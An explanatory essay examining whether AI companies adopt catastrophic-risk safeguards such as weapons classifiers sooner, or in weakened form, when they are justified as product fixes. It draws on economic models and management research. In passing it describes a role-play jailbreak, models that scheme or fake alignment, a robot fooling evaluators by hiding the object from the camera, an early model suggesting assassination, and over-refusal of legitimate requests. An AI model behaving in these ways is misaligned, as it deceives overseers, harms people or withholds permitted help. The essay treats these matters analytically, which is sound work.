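# Justifying catastrophic-risk safeguards as fixes for today's AI products

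## What does it mean to justify a catastrophic-risk safeguard as a product fix?

Companies that build AI systems take measures to keep those systems from contributing to a disaster, such as a chemical weapons attack. Some of these measures also help the companies sell their products today. People who want a company to adopt such a measure can therefore argue that it might prevent a disaster or that it protects the company's business now.

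*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters trained on a written set of rules about chemical weapons, so that a chatbot would not help anyone make them. A manager who never thinks about chemical weapons might also want a filter, to avoid bad publicity. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress, according to *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. OpenAI dealt with this through further training, but a filter could also block such answers.

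The chemical weapons argument is a catastrophic-risk justification, meaning that it supports a safeguard by citing the disaster the safeguard is meant to prevent. The newspaper argument is a product justification, which cites a present benefit to customers, revenue or reputation, or a reduction in legal exposure.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People might cause such harm by misusing AI, or an AI system might cause it by acting against its developers' intent. A chatbot would pose this risk if it guided a terrorist group through the production of nerve gas, but not if it only gave a traveller the wrong train time. Some companies use similar language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential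 risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

A safeguard is any measure meant to lower such a risk. It can be technical, like a lock on a medicine cabinet, or organisational, like a rule that a second pharmacist checks each prescription.

The chatbot filter is a classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs, much as a spam filter labels email. It blocks whatever it labels as dangerous. It makes a false refusal when it blocks a harmless request, such as a student's chemistry question. It can also miss dangerous content, and some users cause this on purpose with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might ask the model to play a chemist in a novel who explains a dangerous recipe. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a field.

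Misuse monitoring means reviewing the use of a model, during or after the event, to find and stop harmful use. It can reveal harmful patterns in requests that look innocent individually, as banks do with card payments. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which can reveal things that behavioural tests would not. An audit examines a developer or a model against a stated standard or claim, and is carried out by a party outside the team responsible.

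### What safety costs and what it can earn

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human values and intentions. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

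An aligned model has a performance tax when it does worse at some task than an unaligned model would. Leike proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs in use to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100 percent. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but counting only the extra computation, as in the first case, gives 30 percent.

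A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing, and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that tax did not depend on the model's size.

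A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a model's initial training and the point where it is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, it took three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the same saving for much more capable models, which will need techniques that researchers are still developing.

Safety work can also delay the start of training. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

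These taxes matter because customers can leave. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways, so the limits may not be the reason. Even a company without competitors has some reason to avoid the tax, since it loses sales for each day of delay.

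Elicit's post defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. Interpretability tools are one of the post's examples, because a tool that might expose deception in a model also helps engineers debug it. Making a model robust against deliberate attack counts as an alignment tax instead, since it can make the model worse at everyday tasks.

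A windfall is close to a negative alignment tax, the subject of *The case for a negative alignment tax*, but a safeguard can be a windfall without having a negative tax. With a negative tax, the aligned system itself is better or cheaper than the unaligned one. A filter that slows a chatbot down has a positive tax, but it can still be a windfall if it protects the company from lawsuits.

The evidence can be mixed even for a single product, such as InstructGPT. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a version of it with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is a large negative performance tax. But Leike points out that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may reduce performance when a model refuses legitimate requests. Customers welcomed a model that tried to help them, but it is much less clear whether they would also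 have chosen one that sometimes refused.

### Two questions about the product justification

The two questions are whether a product justification leads companies to adopt a safeguard sooner and whether it distorts the safeguard. A safeguard is distorted when its scope, strength or measure of success changes in a way that serves the product but weakens protection against catastrophe. For example, a company that buys a filter to protect its brand may aim it at insults and leave out chemistry. It may also loosen the filter to reduce false refusals, or judge it by the number of customer complaints even though the danger comes from one determined attacker among a million users.

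The answers to the two questions can differ. In each of these invented cases, a company is considering a filter against questions about weapons.

| | Protection against catastrophe stays intact | Protection against catastrophe weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **The product justification speeds adoption** | Customers ask for a filter, so the company installs it a year early. It covers weapons in full. | The company installs a filter a year early, but tunes it to catch embarrassing answers. Some weapons questions get through. |
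| **The product justification does not speed adoption** | The company had already decided to install the filter because of weapons. The sales argument changes nothing. | The company had already decided to install the filter. The sales team then persuades it to loosen the settings. |

The top right case is hard to judge because the company gets a safeguard sooner, but a weaker one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the danger stays constant for five years. A weak filter that blocks half of all dangerous requests from the start stops 2.5 years' worth of them. A strong filter that blocks nine-tenths but arrives two years late stops 2.7 years' worth. The results are nearly equal, but the strong filter gains an advantage if the danger grows as models improve, and the weak one does if the company can strengthen it later.

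Even without any distortion, a safeguard may have low transfer, meaning that it fixes today's failures but does little against catastrophic ones. For example, a filter that stops a bored teenager might not stop a trained chemist who keeps trying for a month.

### What would count as evidence

Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find, but they prove the least. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the follow-up to the work of Sharma and colleagues, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the threats that make such filters critical. This is good evidence of how researchers explain the work, but weak evidence of what motivated the executives who decided whether to pay for it.

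It is more telling when a company changes a safeguard after finding out how it affects the product. Sharma and colleagues reported that their filters added 23.7 percent to computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary conversations, and they described the filters as practically viable. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented almost the same figures as a limit on deployment and described a new design meant to lower them. This suggests that product concerns drove at least part of the redesign. That alone does not show distortion, which would require evidence that protection was lost. When people tried to break the new design, one part of it held up substantially better against universal jailbreaks.

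Comparing safeguards that have a commercial use with those that don't mostly helps show whether a product justification affects adoption. If companies adopt both kinds at the same pace, the justification probably has little effect. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to build. Leike's comparison of image generators has the same problem.

An experiment would avoid this problem. A researcher could describe the same filter to many managers, randomly assign each manager one of the two justifications, and record who approves it. Asking the managers to choose the filter's scope and strictness as well would test for distortion. One limitation is that managers who approve a filter in a survey don't have to pay for it.

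### Why companies' reasons are hard to see

It can be hard to learn why a company adopted a safeguard, because companies keep much of this to themselves. Elicit's post gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 2, since many important details of their training never became public, and adds that a startup which found a windfall would have good reason to hide it from competitors. There may also be no single reason for a safeguard, since a researcher can support a filter out of concern about weapons while a lawyer supports the same filter out of concern about lawsuits.

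Sometimes the law requires a company to consider both commercial and public interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before first selling stock to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

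Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying training are compatible with both a catastrophic-risk justification and a commercial one. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them keeps a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands and also protects some of the company's most valuable property. When Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which may or may not be the same one, the stated aim was "a higher standard of safety", and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

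Talking about catastrophe can have commercial value. According to the website The State of AI, it has helped Anthropic stand out from competitors. A company that publicly gives a catastrophic-risk justification for a safeguard may therefore also be giving a product justification.

It helps to rank the sources by how much they can reveal about why a company acted. Court exhibits and internal documents come first because the people who wrote them were addressing colleagues, often before a decision, and had little reason to polish the argument for outsiders. But these documents are scarce, and lawyers choose which emails to show a court based on what will help them win.

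Securities filings come second, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in them. They can contain admissions that no advertisement would. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and a risk's inclusion in such a long list is weak evidence of how much it influenced any decision.

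The intended reader also affects what a company writes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. If Mowshowitz is right, a filing may understate catastrophic-risk reasons, whereas one would expect a safety policy to overstate them.

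Safety policies and reports rank third. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks with safeguards proportional to the risks it identifies. Outsiders can compare a company's later conduct with such a policy. But a company will naturally give catastrophic-risk reasons in a document about catastrophic risk, and it can revise the document later.

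Research papers rank fourth as evidence of a company's reasons, because the people who write them seldom decide what the company deploys. Papers are often the best source on what the researchers built and what it cost.

Statements by former staff come next. Former staff saw the company from the inside and no longer answer to it, but each saw only a part, and some leave angry. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". That is a judgement about danger and doesn't show how the company chose any particular safeguard. The State of AI reports a remark that is more useful here, in which a departing Anthropic researcher named Coxon said that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

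Marketing, which comes last, shows which reasons a company thinks will appeal to customers. It is also the most likely place to find safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary capability or product improvements as progress on safety.

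## Why might a product justification speed adoption, and when should it fail?

Since companies' reasons are hard to see, it helps to work out what a company would do if it cared only about profit. Simple arithmetic shows how a product justification can persuade a company to adopt a safeguard, and why the company may then leave out the part that would matter in a disaster.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company

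Suppose a safeguard costs a company c a year. It brings a yearly product benefit b, for instance by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. It also cuts the yearly probability of a disaster by p, and a disaster would cost the company L_f, where f stands for the firm. A company that only wants profit adopts the safeguard when

b + p·L_f > c

Society has much more to lose than the company does, because most of the victims would not be its shareholders. Replacing L_f with L_s, the loss to everyone, tests whether society gains from the safeguard.

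In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of disaster by 1 in 10,000. A disaster would cost the company $50 billion and society $1 trillion, so the reduction in risk is worth $5 million a year to the company and $100 million to society. If that is the only reason for the safeguard, the company turns it down, although society would be $80 million better off with it. If the safeguard also has a product benefit of $30 million a year, the company's total benefit is $35 million, which exceeds the cost by $15 million, and the company adopts it.

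A product benefit can also lead a company to adopt a safeguard sooner. Suppose the danger grows, so that the amount by which the safeguard reduces the probability of disaster doubles every year. Without a product benefit, the company waits two years, until that reduction reaches 1 in 2,500 and the expected loss avoided matches the safeguard's cost.

A safeguard's commercial benefit exists whether or not anyone argues for it, though, so a product justification adds nothing if the managers already know that a filter will bring in $30 million. Elicit's post on alignment windfalls stresses how much companies don't know. Startups mostly plan a month or two ahead and choose among the options they happen to have noticed, so advocates can change what they build by finding windfalls and publicising them. By this reasoning, a product justification should matter most for safeguards whose benefits are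 new or hard to spot, and least for something like a profanity filter, which any product manager would ask for anyway.

Now suppose the engineers offer a stripped-down version of the safeguard. It catches embarrassing answers but does not screen questions about weapons. It costs only $10 million and brings in the same $30 million.

| | Company's yearly gain | Society's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
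| **No safeguard** | $0 | $0 |
| **Full safeguard** | $15 million | $110 million |
| **Stripped version** | $20 million | $20 million |

The company prefers the stripped version because covering disasters costs an extra $10 million and saves the company only $5 million. Both versions bring the same product benefit, so even a benefit of $300 million would not change the company's preference. The same inequality therefore leads to both adoption and distortion. (Society's column is a bit generous because it counts the whole product benefit as a gain for everyone, and some of the customers may have come from a competitor.)

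The company would keep the disaster coverage if its engineers couldn't practically separate the two parts, or if customers paid at least $5 million more for the full version. Heavier legal liability could also lead it to keep the coverage, but the company's own loss would have to reach $100 billion, and a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has.

Even the stripped version may help a little. Once the company has it, adding the disaster coverage costs $10 million instead of $20 million. If the danger doubles every year, the company breaks even on the addition after one year, while a company with no filter would wait two. This assumes that engineers can add the coverage later at the same price and that somebody notices the danger has grown.

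The developer may not receive the whole product benefit either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer AI. But the developer invests in safety before it bargains over the fee, and the agencies keep part of the gain. The developer may therefore invest less than would maximize the industry's total profit. If the developer in the example above could collect only half of the $30 million, it would break even on the full safeguard. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so this shortfall applies even to everyday accidents that customers notice.

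### When companies reward only what they can measure

A company can also lose protection without deciding to drop it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the tested skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers paid per item may likewise produce more items but neglect quality or wear out the machines.

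An AI company's safety staff are in a similar position. A manager can count complaints and cancelled contracts, but progress against a disaster that has never happened is far harder to measure. If budgets and promotions depend on measurable results, staff will work on the problems that produce them.

How much this matters depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. Say that an extra hour on everyday failures is worth B₁, an extra hour on disaster prevention is worth B₂, and each extra hour on everyday failures takes k hours away from disaster prevention. The net value of encouraging one more hour on everyday failures is then

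B₁ − k·B₂

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation, k is C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the measured task, and C₂₂ is how quickly it becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the unmeasured task. If measurement is exact, the employer should set the reward for the measured task equal to this net value. If measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the reward should be smaller.

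Suppose an hour spent on everyday failures is worth $200, an hour spent on disaster prevention is worth $1,000, and each extra hour of everyday work displaces k hours of disaster prevention. If k is 0.1, encouraging everyday work gains $100 an hour. If k is 0.3, it loses $100 an hour, and the employer would do better to discourage it. But k can also be negative, because fixing everyday failures might produce tools that make disaster prevention easier. If k is −0.1, the gain rises to $300 an hour. Much of the disagreement about product justifications is about the value of k.

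The formula assumes that staff will do some disaster prevention even if they aren't rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will spend some effort on skills that tests miss. The assumption seems reasonable for researchers who took the job because they worry about catastrophe.

Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. An hour of work takes the contractor the same effort whether it is spent on speed or on detail, so any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum and rely on the contractor's willingness to do a reasonable amount of work.

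They also suggest that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weaker ones. An AI company could have one team for product reliability, judged by customer complaints, and another for catastrophic risk, with a fixed budget. This would help a company that wants the protection and fears losing it by accident. It would do little at a company whose owners only want profit, since they have no reason to pay $10 million for coverage that saves them $5 million.

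### Competitors and the prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every AI company invests less in safety than it would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone refuses than when everyone cooperates.

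With three companies, the earlier numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company already has the stripped filter, and a disaster at any one of them would cost each of the three $50 billion, perhaps because governments would shut down the whole industry. Any company can add disaster coverage for $10 million a year, which saves each of the three $5 million a year. One company's yearly gain or loss depends on what the others do, as follows.

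| | This company adds coverage | This company leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither competitor adds coverage** | −$5 million | $0 |
| **One competitor adds coverage** | $0 | $5 million |
| **Both competitors add coverage** | $5 million | $10 million |

In every row the company is $5 million better off leaving the coverage out. If all three leave it out, each gains nothing, when each could have gained $5 million. The table omits the product benefit because the companies get it with or without the coverage. That benefit can solve the dilemma over whether to install a filter and still leave the same dilemma over what the filter covers. A rule that bound all three companies would solve both.

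Competition between AI developers may not be a prisoner's dilemma, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. They get 2 points each if both choose unsafe development and only 1 each if both choose safe development, so within a single round both do better by racing. The dilemma comes from risk that builds up over the whole game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68, multiplied by the chance that they avoid losing everything at the end. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected score only if the final risk is above about 13 percent. Developers who think the risk is lower than that would see no reason for an agreement, even if the public did.

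When the risk is high, companies may slow down without being told to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while the threshold for safe development rises at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.

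Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives reasons to doubt that voluntary restraint goes far enough. In this model, each of three developers gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting their capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If only one developer holds back, most of the benefit disappears because its rivals slow down only partway. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

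In Gan's model, forcing every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, up from 5 percent, only cuts the probability of catastrophe to 53.6 percent. Going slower protects people far more in this scenario. This limits what a product justification can achieve, because customers might pay for some kinds of safety work but probably wouldn't pay a developer to deliver its next model four years late.

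### The optimists

Optimists reply that safeguards improve products more than companies think, or that some safeguards can't be split up, so nobody can sell a partial version.

In *If your AI model is going to sell*, Belfield (2023) argued just after OpenAI released GPT-4 that safety matters commercially because a company can't earn money from a model it has had to withdraw. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made up academic papers, and Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because it made racist statements. ChatGPT, by contrast, stayed online as it grew to more than 100 million users. OpenAI spent six months on safety work while developing GPT-4 and reported that the model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content.

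These cases show that embarrassing failures hurt a company's business, but they are weaker evidence that safety made ChatGPT successful, since Belfield also credits its interface and word of mouth. None of the withdrawn chatbots threatened a catastrophe. Belfield's account of Microsoft's Bing chatbot fits the stripped version quite well. After the chatbot told a journalist it loved them and then threatened them, Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation and stopped the chatbot answering questions about itself. That dealt with the bad publicity, but a cap on messages doesn't change the model's underlying tendencies.

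Elicit's post describes other ways a company might benefit from making its AI safer. Alphabet briefly lost $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error. Volvo spent decades building its brand on safe cars, and an AI company might one day do the same, although Elicit doubts that the public knows enough about AI risks yet. A good safety record may also help a company hire talented people, many of whom would rather work somewhere that fits their morals.

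Governments could make safeguards much more valuable to companies. In early 2020 most people paid little attention to covid, and within weeks whole countries were in lockdown. Some optimists expect a similar reaction as AI becomes more powerful. If experts thought that a system had a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, the press, the public and the security services would not let a company release it. The product benefit of a convincing alignment method would then include the entire value of the system, because the company could not sell the system without it. Even a 50 percent chance of such a reaction would make the research worth a great deal. The weakness in this argument is that officials would have to distinguish a method that works from one that only seems to, and the same optimists expect the official response to be a mess.

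*The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes a way to avoid stripped versions. It starts from the premise that the pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist, so the ideal safety technique would make AI so much more capable that even a developer with no interest in safety would have to use it. A company would have no stripped version to choose, because the safety would be part of what made the system work. One candidate is to build an AI that takes other people's interests into account as part of how it understands and cooperates with them.

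Critics doubt that many techniques are like this. For example, an AI agent that plans before acting becomes more useful if it checks whether the plan will work, and safer if it also checks whether the plan will hurt anyone. But the second check takes slightly longer, so a company in a hurry can drop it and keep the first. Defenders accept this about many existing techniques and place their hopes in ones that researchers haven't discovered yet. Even if safety research makes AI more useful in general, safe AI could still be harder to build than dangerous AI, and the risk of catastrophe depends on that difference.

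In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn makes a narrower claim about products that are profitable and also make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI and now also builds tools for monitoring coding agents. Hobbhahn thinks the market for AGI safety products could be enormous. Security makes up about 5 to 10 percent of IT spending, and if AI takes over much of the economy, keeping it safe might take a similar share.

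The argument depends on two conditions. One is that tools for today's AI must still work on much more capable systems. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of current models, so many tools would carry over. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would fail if future models reasoned in a form people can't follow. But Hobbhahn expects the model's exchanges with other software, such as the code it writes, to stay readable for longer.

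The other condition is that fixing the problems customers complain about also helps with the problems that could cause a catastrophe. Customers want to stop models leaking company secrets, while safety researchers want to stop a model inside an AI company from secretly working against it. Some solutions would help with both. Access controls that keep a dishonest employee away from sensitive files can also keep out a misaligned AI. A good method for understanding a model's internal computations would also help with both, but nobody has invented one yet.

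These conditions determine p in the inequality. If either fails, p is close to zero and a monitor does almost nothing to prevent catastrophe, even if it is very profitable. Hobbhahn warns of this danger, saying that a company can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit in many ways. The choice of product is also disputed. Hobbhahn favours monitoring, whereas Elicit suspects in its post that tools around an AI system will have less impact than an AI system that is itself built to be trustworthy. Hobbhahn's company and Elicit each sell the kind of product they recommend.

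### Objections and replies

Customers can only reward the safety they can see. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to fool the people evaluating it by putting its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was holding something. A chatbot that always sounds careful could similarly fool customers into thinking it is safe. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, in The Gradient, raises the related concern that methods for aligning Claude and GPT may not be well suited to averting catastrophe, because these are products whose customers mostly have mundane tasks in mind.

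But some customers do look closely. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so an answer that only sounds right is no good to them. Evidence is also becoming easier to find. Hobbhahn reports that since late 2024 researchers have seen "baby versions" of failures that were once theoretical, such as models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. This is a reasonably good answer for failures that show up in ordinary use, but it doesn't help much with a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. For such cases, Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors and tests designed to reveal hidden misalignment.

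Another objection is that the market provides no information about rare disasters. Suppose one company's AI has a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 and its competitor's AI has ten times that risk. There is about a 99 percent chance that neither will have a disaster in ten years, so no one could tell from sales figures which company was more dangerous.

People who favour safety businesses reply that nonprofits often get no useful feedback. A research group can spend years on a tool that nobody uses if it keeps persuading funders, while a business finds out within months whether anyone uses its product. That is a real advantage, but a company can quickly learn to make something that sells without learning whether it prevents disasters. The feedback helps with safety only if everyday and catastrophic failures have similar causes, so this reply will not persuade anyone who doubts Hobbhahn's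 two conditions.

Fixing everyday failures can also hide a warning. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have used an existing method, training from human feedback, to make its Bing chatbot behave better. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the method might not have worked on more capable systems, and the chatbot's strange conversations alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm.

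Making AI safer also makes it more profitable, which may speed up the development of dangerous systems. A more reliable model brings in more money to train the next one and can also help with AI research. After ChatGPT's success, Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to fund work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it adds to usefulness, because companies will fund the useful work anyway.

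The usual reply is that a small firm selling monitors adds little to what hundreds of people at each large developer already do by working on capabilities full time. But if customers are holding back because they don't trust AI agents, a monitor that reassures them could lead to a lot more spending. The reply also doesn't apply to large developers, because when a safeguard opens a new market for them, the revenue directly funds their next model.

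A safeguard can also make a catastrophe more likely by making a dangerous system safe enough to sell. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn its developer $2 billion and be worth $10 billion to society, including the developer. As before, a disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the risk of disaster is below 4 percent, but society gains only if it is below 1 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the developer keeps the system off the market. A safeguard that cuts the risk to 2 percent makes the release profitable, so the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 2 percent.

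A much better safeguard would take the system past the valley. Guest and colleagues also propose licences, so that a regulator could block a release that is good for the developer but not for society. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable overall. The valley is a concern for product justifications because a sales team would ask for a safeguard that is just good enough to allow a launch.

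### When the company is trying to satisfy someone else

Buck Shlegeris examines a related model of companies in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In the model, a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it uses this safety budget on whatever reduces risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to increase the budget.

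This works well for a developer that shares the advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a disaster would be more likely if a competitor caught up. It can also work for a developer that doesn't share them. Suppose valued employees threaten to quit, and the company agrees to changes costing up to $10 million. If the employees understand the risks and get to choose the changes, they will pick the ones that protect people most.

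The model fails when the company is trying to satisfy a third party with different beliefs or priorities. Redwood Research's post gives as examples staff who haven't thought much about the issue, outside assessors who have to justify their conclusions to an audience, and governments that write particular measures into law. The company will then choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. It might spend the $10 million on a glossy safety report, even if covering weapons questions would have cost the same and reduced the risk far more. There is then no general safety budget for advocates to increase, and more pressure may just produce more reports.

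Customers are also a third party of this kind. Most want a product that works and doesn't embarrass them, so a company can satisfy them without doing much about catastrophe. An advocate who wins an argument by pointing to customers has therefore given the company a reason to please customers. Whether the company also gets protection against catastrophe depends on how closely that protection is connected to what customers want.

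Shlegeris concludes that advocates should consider a measure's cost, but also how easy it is to explain, who already supports it, and whether outsiders can verify it. They should also favour techniques that still work when the company isn't very sincere about them. This is one reason Shlegeris is interested in AI control, which aims to stop an AI from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Outsiders can test such measures more reliably than they can test whether an AI has good intentions. A weapons filter has a similar advantage, because an outsider with access to the model can try to get past it.

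## What do experiments and other industries show about the business case for safety?

The calculations so far assume a company that cares only about profit. But managers make a company's decisions, and they may approve a safeguard out of guilt or reject a profitable one because the person proposing it was unconvincing. Advocates who use a product justification expect managers to respond better to an argument about money than to one about danger. Management researchers have tested similar expectations about charity, diversity and the environment. They call an argument from the company's own interest a business case.

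### How employees win managers' support

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the basic theory of "issue selling", or how subordinates bring issues to senior managers, in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). Senior managers can't attend to everything, so what gets their attention depends heavily on which issues subordinates raise and how. The seller decides how to describe the issue, whether to bundle it with others, whether to raise it publicly or privately, and whether to find allies first. Sellers also put their reputation at risk, since a manager who thinks one issue was a waste of time may not listen to the next.

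A researcher who wants a weapons filter could therefore describe it to the head of sales as brand protection, or bundle it with a profanity filter that the sales team already wants. That might get it approved faster, but the description can also change what people think they have agreed to. Rice Business describes a model by the management professor Scott Sonenshein in which an issue's language and meaning both shift as employees tailor it to decision-makers. If everyone involved comes to think of the filter as brand protection, someone may eventually question how much computation it spends on nerve gas.

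Employees tend to think that a business argument is safer than a moral one. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016), a set of conference slides, cites earlier research in which managers avoided talking about morality when they wanted to influence employees, and employees did the same with managers. The slides also quote Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who cancelled the company's events in Indiana in 2015 to protest a state religious freedom law. Benioff said "I deliberately sought to make a business case", and not a moral one, which suggests that even a chief executive may choose a commercial argument for its effect on the audience.

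People can also choose the numbers in a business case strategically. *The Business Case for Sustainability* (2024) describes how people inside companies build these cases by concealing their beliefs, making dubious claims and relying on the authority of a spreadsheet. An advocate who needs a filter's benefit to exceed its $20 million cost would be tempted to inflate the estimated benefit to $30 million. The company might then adopt the filter sooner, but the filter would be at risk as soon as a new finance director checked the figure.

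### When moral arguments work better

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) tested whether employees are right to prefer economic language. They ran three surveys of people at work and one experiment in which participants judged short invented scenarios.

Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled a time they had spoken to a superior about a social issue, such as local charity, disaster relief or the treatment of women and racial minorities at work. The other surveyed 176 people, both employees and the managers they had tried to persuade. The employees reported how much moral and economic language they had used, and the managers reported how successful the attempts had been. This is a better design than relying on memory alone, because the people who made the argument did not also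 judge its success.

Moral language was the most influential, especially when employees tied it to the organisation's own values or mission. Rice Business gives the example that a campaign for clean drinking water would more easily persuade managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. Moral arguments worked less well when the issue didn't fit the company's goals. Economic language did not do well either. In the slides, which summarise five studies from an earlier stage of the same research, Mayer reports no effect for the business case.

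The effects don't look large. A chart in the slides covers only the range from 5 to 6 on the scale that measured success, so the differences it shows are less than one point.

Mayer and colleagues also examined why moral language worked. They found evidence that managers responded because they expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, rather than because they wanted to do good. A manager who mainly wants to avoid guilt may be content with a safeguard that looks adequate. But the researchers measured whether managers supported an issue, not the quality of what they then paid for.

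Surveys also can't show that moral language caused the success, since employees may have used it when they already knew that a manager was sympathetic. The vignette experiment avoids this problem, but its participants judged imaginary situations. The weak results for economic language may also partly reflect weak economic arguments, because many of the issues offered companies little financial benefit. It is hard to make an honest business case for disaster relief, but easy to make one for a filter that keeps a large customer from leaving.

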